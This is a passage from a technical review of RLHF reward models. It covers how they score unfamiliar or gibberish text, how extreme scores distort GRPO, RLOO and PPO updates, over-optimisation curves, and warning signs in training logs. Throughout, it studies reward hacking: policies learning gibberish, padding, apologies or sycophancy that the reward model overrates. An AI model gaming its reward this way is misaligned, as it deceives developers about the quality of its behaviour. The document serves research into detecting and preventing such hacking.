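| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

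Hong and colleagues emphasise the hard pairs because earlier research found that accuracy on them best predicts how well a trained policy performs, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing about it. If that is right, the trade-off is worthwhile. The λ = 0 row is a public Skywork reward model that the team did not train, so other differences in training may have affected its results. The other three rows don't have this problem and show the same trade-off.

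They also used the reward models to train policies. In one experiment, the gold reward stopped rising halfway through training with the plain reward model but continued to rise with the regularised one. In another, the policy trained with the regularised model gave answers that were 39% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. The paper describes this gain of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase, which is correct as a ratio. The shorter answers are the more impressive result, since reward models often score long answers too highly.

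All the responses in these tests came from ordinary chat models, and none were nonsense. The results show a modest improvement on mildly unfamiliar answers, but they do not show whether the penalty would lower the score of gibberish.

The same experiments confirm on newer models that unfamiliar responses cause more trouble than unfamiliar prompts. With the plain loss, a reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had a τ of 0.71 on new prompts with responses from the original 17 language models. When the responses came from new language models, τ was 0.59 on new prompts and no higher on familiar ones. Part of the drop may be because the new models' answers were harder to rank. The original 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker systems, while the four new ones were all small and may have been closer in quality.

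### Nonsense is missing from the data

Preference data usually consist of language models' attempts to answer a prompt, and even the rejected responses tend to be grammatical and relevant. A reward model trained on these data therefore has few examples of how to score a response that isn't an answer. Developers collect such data because training a policy requires fine distinctions between plausible answers, and paying annotators to reject random text would seem a waste of money.

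Gaps in the training data can also limit attempts to make a reward model more robust. *reWordBench* (2025) tests how much accuracy falls when the inputs are rewritten, for example by paraphrasing. Extra regularisation made a reward model more robust in general, but not on safety questions. *reWordBench* attributes this to the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data.

The few odd examples in the training data may have a large influence. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained reward models built on Llama 2 to predict whether an answer to a factual question was right (reward 1) or wrong (reward 0). For questions on familiar subjects, half of the training answers were right. For questions beyond the underlying language model's knowledge, one version of the data contained only right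 answers and another only wrong ones.

Both reward models could distinguish right answers from wrong ones on familiar questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards 1 and the second's towards 0, whether or not the answer was right. This happens because a network can't predict the correct reward for each unfamiliar example during training, but it can lower its loss by predicting the average reward of such examples. It then makes the same prediction for unfamiliar examples after training.

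This may explain why random text usually scores low. The strangest responses in preference data are probably failures, such as answers that break off or repeat themselves, and annotators mostly reject them. A reward model trained on these could learn to give strange text low scores, even when the text is much stranger than the training examples. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it used fixed rewards of 0 and 1 instead of comparisons, and obscure facts instead of nonsense.

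### Do scores keep growing or level off?

Theories of how neural networks extrapolate give conflicting predictions about text that is far from the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied simple networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. They proved that the predictions of a two-layer network of this kind approach a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction, the same pattern as in the example with the exclamation marks. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a squared-error loss, but in experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation just outside the training range.

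The line along which a network extrapolates can have the wrong slope. Xu and colleagues show that a network extrapolates correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction. When one input feature had the same value throughout the training data, their networks extrapolated badly even for linear functions. Nearly all responses in preference data are coherent, so by this theory a reward model could give gibberish a very high or very low score.

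Unlike these networks, reward models are transformers, which contain normalisation layers that repeatedly rescale the numbers passing through the network. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for a broad class of infinitely wide networks without such a layer, some training data lead to predictions that grow without limit. Adding a single normalisation layer to such a network keeps the average prediction within a finite bound, however strange the input. In their experiments with small networks that had this layer, predictions levelled off soon after the inputs left the training range.

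The theorem doesn't guarantee sensible scores. It assumes a squared-error loss with fixed targets, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss has no fixed targets and keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores widens. The theorem's bound also grows with the amount of training data. Ziomek and colleagues also show that some weights fit the training data perfectly but still produce arbitrarily large outputs despite normalisation, so the guarantee depends on which weights training finds.

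The weights of a trained reward model give a rough limit on its scores. Llama and Qwen models have a normalisation layer just before the head. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this layer sets the norm to √4,096 = 64, then multiplies each number by a learned factor. (The norm can still vary between responses, because the factors amplify some numbers more than others.) If all the factors and the norm of the head were 1, every score would lie between −64 and +64. Scores are therefore bounded, but the range is wide enough for nonsense to outscore good answers.

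In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found instead that predictions often moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the single prediction that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. They observed this on eight datasets, only one of which, a set of Amazon reviews, was text.

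Their explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the few patterns that mattered in training. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's built-in constants, which don't change with the input. They found similar behaviour in image networks with normalisation layers.

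The Bradley–Terry loss has no single best constant score, because scoring every response −20 gives the same loss as scoring every response +20. The theory therefore predicts that a reward model will give very strange responses similar scores, but not what those scores will be.

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy and its confidence, which is the probability the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the higher-scored response. They then calculated the expected calibration error, the average difference between the two across ten groups of predictions sorted by confidence. This error was 14.5% for English summaries. It rose to 20.0% when they translated only the summaries and fell to 10.8% when they translated only the prompts.

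The effect of scrambling the summaries depended on how many words were changed. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence also fell, closing the gap with accuracy, and calibration was better than on the original text. Confidence depends only on the difference between two scores, so heavily scrambled summaries must have received more similar scores. The good calibration is less meaningful than it seems, because it is unclear which of two heavily scrambled summaries people would prefer.

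The random strings that Zhang and colleagues tested all scored within a narrow range, well below GPT-5's answers. This fits levelling off better than straight-line growth in arbitrary directions, which should give random strings widely varying scores, some of them far above those of good answers. The scores don't all level off at the same value, since scrambled responses scored even lower than random tokens on the same reward model, and the value isn't close to the score of an average answer. The best explanation for the low scores is probably the one from the factual-question experiment, that reward models score very strange text like the oddest text in their training data, which annotators mostly rejected.

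This trend does not hold for inputs found by searching for high scores. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that images altered to fool a classifier produced stronger signals than ordinary images and moved the predictions further from the constant. They suggest that the search finds inputs that match the patterns the network responds to. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 may work in the same way, although confirming this would require measuring the reward model's hidden states.

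A search isn't always necessary. In another of their experiments, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added more speckled noise. The network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. GRM-Gemma2-2B might have given extra points for asterisks because of a similar shortcut, treating bold text as a sign of quality.

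## What does one extreme score do to a training update?

When a policy samples a response with an extreme score, the effect on training depends on how the algorithm turns scores into advantages. For each sampled response y to prompt x, the algorithm changes the policy's weights in proportion to

A(y) · ∇ log π(y|x).

The second factor is the direction that makes the response more likely, so a positive advantage A raises the response's probability and a negative one lowers it. The three most common algorithms compute A differently, and an outlier harms each in a different way.

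### Three advantage formulas

For a group of G responses with scores r₁, …, r_G, GRPO's formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to RLHF, compares each score with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − mean of the other G − 1 scores.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's advantage up to a constant factor, which is 7/8 for eight responses. GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in that it also divides by the standard deviation.

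Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is older and needs only one response per prompt. It uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from the prompt and the text so far. In its simplest form, the advantage at token t is

A_t = r − V(s_t),

where V(s_t) is the critic's prediction (the value estimate) and the KL penalty is left out. A more general formula also uses the critic's predictions at later tokens, but Ahmadian and colleagues got the highest rewards with the simple form. PPO then standardises over the whole batch. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, it subtracts the mean of all the advantages and divides by their standard deviation.

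### One outlier among eight scores

Suppose a policy generates eight responses to a prompt, and seven of them score 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.6. The table shows what happens to the worst and best of these seven when the eighth scores an ordinary 1.2, then −30, then +40. For the PPO rows, suppose also that the critic predicts 1.2 for all eight, and that the batch contains 1,024 responses whose scores, apart from the eighth response's, vary around the critic's predictions as much as these seven do.

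| Algorithm | Eighth score | Advantage of the 0.8 response | Advantage of the 1.6 response | Advantage of the eighth response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.2 | −1.57 | +1.57 | 0 |
| GRPO | −30 | +0.34 | +0.42 | −2.64 |
| GRPO | +40 | −0.41 | −0.35 | +2.65 |
| RLOO | 1.2 | −0.46 | +0.46 | 0 |
| RLOO | −30 | +4.00 | +4.91 | −31.20 |
| RLOO | +40 | −6.00 | −5.09 | +38.80 |
| PPO | 1.2 | −1.57 | +1.57 | 0 |
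| PPO | −30 | −0.37 | +0.43 | −30.94 |
| PPO | +40 | −0.35 | +0.29 | +31.30 |

Under GRPO, the score of −30 raises the group's standard deviation from 0.25 to 10.3. This shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst of the seven ordinary responses to a fortieth of its normal size, so the policy learns almost nothing about which of them is better. Even the worst of the seven gets a positive advantage.

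Making the outlier more extreme hardly changes this. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that as one score in a group of G responses moves away from the rest, the size of its advantage approaches √(G − 1), and the others all approach 1/√(G − 1) with the opposite sign. For eight responses the limits are 2.65 and 0.38, so a score of −3,000 would have nearly the same effect as −30. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which lowers the limits to 2.475 and 0.354. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives these figures for one right answer among eight, where the arithmetic is the same.

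Li and colleagues also measured the loss of contrast on real reward-model scores. They shifted one score in each of 5,000 groups of 16 responses to maths problems. A shift of four standard deviations left 14.5% of the normal contrast among the other responses' advantages, and a shift of 16 left 3.6%. The standard deviation used was that of all the scores, 1.165, while the typical spread within a group was only 0.165. A score that is mildly unusual across the whole dataset can therefore be a huge outlier among responses to the same prompt.

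The shifts were artificial, so the test doesn't show how often such outliers occur. When Li and colleagues trained a policy with advantages designed to resist outliers, accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by an average of only one percentage point, so outliers probably did little damage in that setting.

RLOO keeps the gap between the best and worst ordinary responses at 0.91 points, but a score of −30 adds about 4.5 to each of their advantages, roughly five times the gap. The outlier's own advantage has no limit. A score of −300 would give it an advantage of −301 and each of the other responses about +43. Many training programs cap the overall size of an update, which prevents one response from severely damaging the policy's weights but also shrinks the contribution of every other response in the batch.

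Under PPO, the ordinary responses' advantages keep their signs because their baseline comes from the critic, not the outlier. But one score of −30 raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.25 to 1.0, so the other 1,023 responses get about a quarter of their normal advantages, even though nearly all of them answer different prompts. The outlier's own advantage is twelve times as large as under GRPO, because the limit of √(G − 1) applies to any standardised set of numbers and rises to about 32 when G is the batch size of 1,024.

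PPO and GRPO also clip probability ratios, which stops an update from pushing a token further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. This limits repeated steps on the same batch but not the first step, when no probability has changed yet. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and that removing it made no meaningful difference.

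### Damage to the value estimate

An outlier can also affect later PPO updates through the critic, which learns by minimising the squared error (V − r)² between its prediction V and the score r. If the critic predicts 1.2, the squared error is 0.16 for a score of 1.6 and 973 for a score of −30. The gradient with respect to the prediction is proportional to V − r, so its magnitude is 78 times as large for the outlier.

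The constant prediction that minimises squared error over the eight responses is their mean score, which is −2.7 with the low outlier and 6.05 with the high one. Suppose training moves the critic's prediction a tenth of the way to that mean. After the low outlier, the critic predicts 0.81, so an answer that scores 0.8 looks average. After the high outlier, it predicts 1.69, which is more than even the best of the seven ordinary answers scores. Standardising over the batch removes an error that is the same for every prompt, but not one that affects only similar prompts. GRPO and RLOO avoid this problem because they compute a new baseline for every group.

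Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, blame large scores for unstable critics. In their PPO runs, the critic's loss was much steadier when they bounded the scores between 0 and 1. This alone proves little, because smaller scores automatically produce smaller squared errors. Their comparison of algorithms is better evidence, because bounded scores helped PPO and A2C, which use critics, more than they helped GRPO, which has none.

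A critic can predict extreme values even when the rewards are not extreme. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), the rewards were all 0 or 1, but a critic with an unbounded output predicted values outside the range from 0 to 1, and training became unstable. Restricting its predictions to that range fixed the problem. Reward-model scores have no fixed range, so a developer would have to impose one before using this fix.

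A good critic estimates the final score at each token from the text so far, so it can learn to predict a low score as soon as an answer turns into nonsense. The tokens after that point then get advantages close to zero, and most of the negative advantage falls on the tokens where the answer went wrong. GRPO and RLOO instead give every token in the response the same advantage.

### Why high outliers are more dangerous

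A low outlier tends to become rarer during training, because the update makes that response less likely. The policy then samples it less often, so it disrupts fewer later updates. This is the right outcome if the response really was nonsense. The main drawback is the comparisons wasted in the meantime. If 1% of a policy's responses are low outliers, about 8% of groups of eight contain at least one, or roughly ten groups in a batch of 128 groups.

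In those groups, the mediocre responses get positive advantages. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) gives an example in which every original response is correct, so the group would normally produce no update. Adding a response with a reward of zero gives each correct response a positive advantage, which is +0.35 when there are seven of them.

Reinforcing mediocre answers in this way doesn't make the policy drift towards mediocrity over many groups. The neighbours are random samples from the policy, and if every sample gets the same push, the pushes cancel out on average. Each single update is noisier, though, and under GRPO it still loses the comparison between the neighbours.

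Replacing the group mean with the median solves only part of this problem. *MC-GRPO* (2026) found that a median baseline gave higher training rewards in groups of two responses and slightly higher rewards in groups of four. In the worked example, subtracting the median of 1.15 and dividing by the typical distance from it would give the seven ordinary responses advantages between −0.03 and +0.04. They would no longer all be reinforced, but the policy would still learn almost nothing from the differences between them. Li and colleagues prove that this happens with any outlier-resistant baseline if the outlier still counts towards the standard deviation.

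Large negative advantages are also risky because they don't specify what the policy should write instead. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found training without a critic less stable than PPO and suspected that negative updates were the cause. They multiplied negative rewards by a constant below one and left positive rewards unchanged, which made training steadier. They don't report how large the improvement was.

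If the eighth response instead gets an outlier score of +40, its advantage under GRPO is +2.65, and the update makes all seven ordinary answers less likely, including the best. The policy is then more likely to produce the outlier again, which gives later updates more chances to reinforce it.

The push toward the outlier continues after it stops being rare. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when a group contains only two levels of reward, each high-scoring response gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊), where n₊ is the number of high-scoring responses and n₋ the number of others. In a group of eight, one copy of the outlier gets 2.65. Two copies get 1.73 each, for a total of 3.46, and four get 1 each, for a total of 4. With more copies the total falls, reaching zero when all eight responses are copies. The group then has no ordinary answer for the policy to learn from, and even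 if it had one, the scores would favour the nonsense.

GRPO's cap on advantages doesn't stop a policy from learning to produce high-scoring gibberish. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO in groups of eight, so no response could have an advantage above 2.65, but the policy still came to produce gibberish that outscored good answers. A response can become more common over many updates as long as its advantage stays positive.

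A wrongly high score can do more damage than a wrongly low one. If a reward model gives a good answer −30, the policy becomes less likely to produce that kind of answer and may stop altogether, but it can still produce other good answers. If the reward model gives nonsense +40, the policy can stop producing good answers of any kind.

### Group or batch standardisation?

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue that algorithms should standardise advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group of responses to the same prompt. One version samples a single response per prompt. Another samples several, subtracts the group mean, then divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

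Part of their case is a proof that GRPO's advantages are biased. A response's own score contributes to the standard deviation used to normalise it, so large deviations shrink more than small ones. This objection is fair when the scores are accurate, but when a score is nonsensical, the same bias limits the outlier's advantage to 2.65.

They also warn that GRPO's advantages can explode when all the scores in a group are nearly equal. The same limit prevents this, but tiny differences do get advantages as large as real ones. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, which GRPO treats alike. On open-ended tasks, the paper's policy improved faster and reached higher rewards when the advantages weren't divided by the standard deviation.

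Hu and colleagues' third claim is that batch standardisation is robust to outliers, because the mean and standard deviation of 1,024 or more responses are nearly constant. That holds for ordinary scores. In the worked example, a single −30 still quadruples the batch's standard deviation. Their version with a group mean combines two weaknesses here:

| Advantage with one score of −30 | Within the group (GRPO) | Group mean, batch standard deviation |
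|---|---|---|
| The outlier | −2.64 | −28.8 |
| Its seven neighbours | +0.34 to +0.42 | +3.7 to +4.5 |
| Best ordinary answer to another prompt | +1.57 | +0.42 |

The mediocre answers to the same prompt get about ten times the advantage of the best answers to other prompts. Under GRPO, an extreme score wipes out the comparisons within its own group but does not affect the other 127 groups. GRPO is therefore safer when scores can be extreme, while batch standardisation is better when the scores in a group are nearly tied. Developers can avoid much of this trade-off by clipping or rescaling the scores first.

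Experiments haven't settled the matter, because most use maths problems with rewards for right and wrong answers, where no score can be extreme. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on such problems, using eight responses per prompt and 1,024 per batch. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation worked best. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group standard deviation, dividing by the batch standard deviation and not dividing at all on an 8-billion-parameter model. All three performed similarly, with the batch version marginally ahead.

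Results with graded rewards are mixed. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the reward for an item was the share of people who had named it. Under group scaling, an item named by one person out of 40 could get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps, but on another model, with a control on response length, group scaling did better than batch scaling.

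Hu and colleagues' test is the most relevant because its Bradley–Terry reward model was trained on about 700,000 human comparisons. Their method, which used one response per prompt, scored 46.7 on a chat benchmark, and GRPO, which used four, scored 46.8. GRPO's policy moved away from the reference model much faster, which they interpret as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. The difference in speed may come from the number of responses rather than from standardisation. They don't report how many extreme scores occurred in either run.

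## What happens to the policy over a whole training run?

Over a long run, the reward model's score usually keeps rising while answer quality rises, levels off and then falls. A response can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training reinforces it in both cases. In published examples, the degraded responses mostly contain padding, stock phrases or broken English rather than pure gibberish, but nobody seems to have counted how often each occurs.

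### Why does selection favour errors?

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If a response scores s, its expected quality is

E[quality | score = s] = s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)) = s / 2.

The highest-scoring of ten responses has an average score of 2.18, but half of that is error, so its average quality is 1.09. Selecting with a perfect reward model would give an average quality of 1.54.

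Under these assumptions, more selection wastes effort but never lowers quality, because quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't explain why quality eventually fell in their experiments. They think it fell mainly because optimisation moves the responses away from the reward model's training data, which weakens the link between score and quality.

A few badly overrated responses are enough to make quality fall. Suppose one response in a thousand is strange, with a quality of −3 and a score of +10. The table gives the average score and quality of the selected response with and without them.

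| N | Score, ordinary errors only | Quality, ordinary errors only | Score, with strange responses | Quality, with strange responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.01 | −1.05 |

With ten samples, a strange response rarely appears. With a thousand, at least one appears 63% of the time, and it always scores highest and is selected. The average score of the selected responses is therefore higher than with fewer samples, but their average quality is below that of an unselected response.

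Training a policy can search much further than best-of-1,000 sampling, which has a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats from the reference model (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). Training runs can reach 200 nats, and best-of-N would need about 10^87 samples to get that far. Training can get that far because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, so a response that was once extremely rare can become common in stages. Comparing KL divergences exaggerates the difference, since some of a policy's drift has no effect on the score.

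### The early experiments

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) trained several policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had annotators compare the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, annotators liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the policies with higher scores wrote worse summaries.

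The team published samples from a policy that had drifted 250 nats. Its summary of a post about a replacement at work who watched Netflix all day begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The word "postponees" also appears in its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a broken fridge and unemployment, so the policy was filling in a template for each post. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The reward model apparently still gave higher scores to relevant summaries, even though it no longer penalised terrible writing.

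Simpler measures of quality fail in the same way. When the team used best-of-N to maximise ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

Two years later, Gao and colleagues measured the whole curve. They used up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by their gold reward model to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. Gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, and these formulas fitted the results:

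best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold reward relative to the initial policy's average. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies. The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed with reward-model size.

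Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Small reductions in β can therefore delay the peak a lot in reinforcement learning. If α/β rises from 3.5 to 4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 148 nats to 403. The decline after the peak is also gradual in reinforcement learning, with gold reward returning to its starting level at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence, compared with four times for best-of-N.

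Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold at the very start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

More training data also improved the results, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, the reward models did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than the smaller one because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

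The main weakness of this design is that the gold reward model is also a neural network. If it shares an error with the smaller reward models, a policy can exploit that error without lowering the gold reward. Human-judged quality could therefore peak before the gold reward does.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

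### How soon does quality fall in newer experiments?

The turning point depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimisation method, so there is no general figure for it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give the clearest recent measurement in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against reward models with 70 million or 160 million, and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters for the gold reward. In the first round of training, the average gold reward became negative once the policy had drifted beyond about 200 nats. The KL penalty was too weak to prevent this, because with a coefficient of 0.0001 it subtracted only 0.02 points at that distance.

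They then tested a common remedy, which is to collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. After four rounds, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Results were best when they kept the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original version each time. But the gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

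Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns of this kind. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, their formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit grows with log k, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. This assumes that each round continues from the last policy and that α and β stay the same. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, however, the average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The first round had already trained the policy past its peak, and later training couldn't repair the damage. Short rounds that stop before the peak might work better.

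These models are tiny by current standards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

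Their theory explains the slow growth. It treats a policy as choosing among responses whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that may drift by K nats can then gain at most about

σ√(2 · min{K, log(pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further drift brings no more improvement because the comparisons contain no more information about which responses are best. Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more nats of useful drift.

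The theory gives an upper limit but doesn't explain why quality falls. In the proofs, the reward model scores each response at its expected quality given the data, so a response that the data contain no information about gets an average score. Optimising this reward model can never lower expected quality. Real reward models can give unfamiliar responses far higher scores, which is how further drift comes to lower quality rather than just failing to raise it.

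The evidence for the exact formula is also mixed. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M 99.0%, but the difference was statistically significant for the larger reward models. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, and their experiments stayed within about 9 nats of the reference model, so the budget of log(pM) may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

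### Do better reward models give better policies?

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests this directly by training the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using PPO with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. For most prompts, the benchmark asks a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. The table shows four of the reward models. Its last two columns cover different tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

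| Reward model | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 54.5 | 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, two datasets | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, one dataset, three passes | 49.8 | 60.2 | 48.0 |
| Built on Tulu, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |

Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. They predicted PPO results poorly, except that very bad reward models trained bad policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best best-of-16 results but barely improved the policy in training. A much less accurate one, built on the same language model as the policy, raised the policy's average score by six points.

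The developers conclude that a reward model should share its origins with the policy and that its training prompts should resemble those used in PPO. They don't establish why shared origins matter, but the reward model may be more reliable on text that resembles its own language model's output. PPO keeps changing the kind of responses the reward model has to score, whereas in best-of-16 every response comes from the unchanged policy.

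These results give little evidence about how long training stays safe, because each figure is for the best checkpoint of a run. A policy that improved and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed good.

The benchmark shows progress on irrelevant answers. The top reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, picked the on-topic answer out of four 98.4% of the time. But high accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't rule out large errors on others, since reward models from this series also gave high scores to the gibberish that outscored GPT-5.

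The first RewardBench was an even worse predictor of results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results.

### What do over-optimised policies write?

In most of the reported failures, the policy's responses are still readable. Gao and colleagues saw policies give very long answers when short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Lambert writes that too much RLHF can make a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid, even when no measurement shows that it is exploiting the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes policies that narrow to a small set of safe but unhelpful responses.

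The garbled Reddit summaries are closer to nonsense. The clearest example is the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues produced through training, but their set-up was artificial. In an ordinary run, optimisation leads to padding and apologies more easily than to nonsense, because the policy already produces them.

Published examples may understate how often policies break down completely, because developers can stop a run when its outputs turn to gibberish and have little reason to write about it. Mild failures are probably underreported too, since something like a slight excess of apologies is easy to miss.

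### Warning signs in the training logs

A rising reward-model score is almost useless as evidence that training is going well, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and its curve had no bend where gold reward began to fall.

KL divergence is more useful, but only if someone has already found the peak for a similar set-up. A threshold from best-of-N would be far too strict for PPO, because it takes much more KL divergence to improve or over-optimise a policy with PPO than with best-of-N. In runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a policy that has drifted 20 nats after 1,000 steps may have drifted 80 after 2,000.

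Longer answers are easy to detect, but it is hard to tell from length alone whether the policy has improved. In the 2020 summarisation work, controlling for length removed only about a third of the largest RLHF policy's advantage over ordinary supervised training, so a developer who stopped training as soon as answers got longer would have lost a real improvement.

Stock phrases are a stronger sign, especially when they appear in answers to unrelated prompts. Anyone who read a few of the garbled Reddit summaries side by side would have noticed the template. This check takes little effort, but it works best for crude failures, and a policy that states falsehoods more confidently could pass it.

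A loss of variety in the policy's outputs doesn't necessarily mean that training has gone wrong, because successful training also concentrates probability on good answers. But it can make an over-optimised policy harder to repair. Wolf and colleagues tried to repair such policies by continuing to train them, and they blame declining variety for their failure.

The policy's hidden states may also help detect over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared eight over-optimised responses with eight normal ones and found clear differences in how similar their hidden states were. Sixteen responses are too few to tell how often a monitor based on these differences would raise false alarms or miss a new kind of failure.

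A separate measure of quality, such as a benchmark or a second reward model, is much better evidence, but an average can hide a growing problem. In a robotics example from *CriticHack* (2026), a policy succeeded at its task more often during training while one specific type of failure also became more common. Wolf and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared the full distributions of scores from the trained and gold reward models, after putting both on a common scale. At high KL divergence the distributions moved apart again, even in later rounds where the averages were close.

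Fresh human judgments are the most reliable check. Developers can ask annotators to compare pairs of the policy's current answers and see how often the reward model agrees. In the summarisation work, agreement was 62% on answers from a trained policy. At 50%, the score no longer helps distinguish that policy's good answers from its bad ones. A hundred comparisons give a standard error of about five percentage points, so detecting a moderate decline takes several hundred. Agreement can also fall for a harmless reason, which is that the answers have become too similar in quality for people to choose between them easily. Asking annotators to compare current answers with those from an earlier checkpoint avoids this ambiguity by showing directly whether the policy is still improving.

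## Does a KL penalty keep the policy away from nonsense?

A KL penalty can outweigh a high score on random-looking text, but only if its coefficient β is large enough relative to the scale of the scores. It gives little protection against odd responses that the reference model occasionally produces.

### What nonsense costs

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is the average, over the policy's responses, of

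r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

The policy that maximises it is

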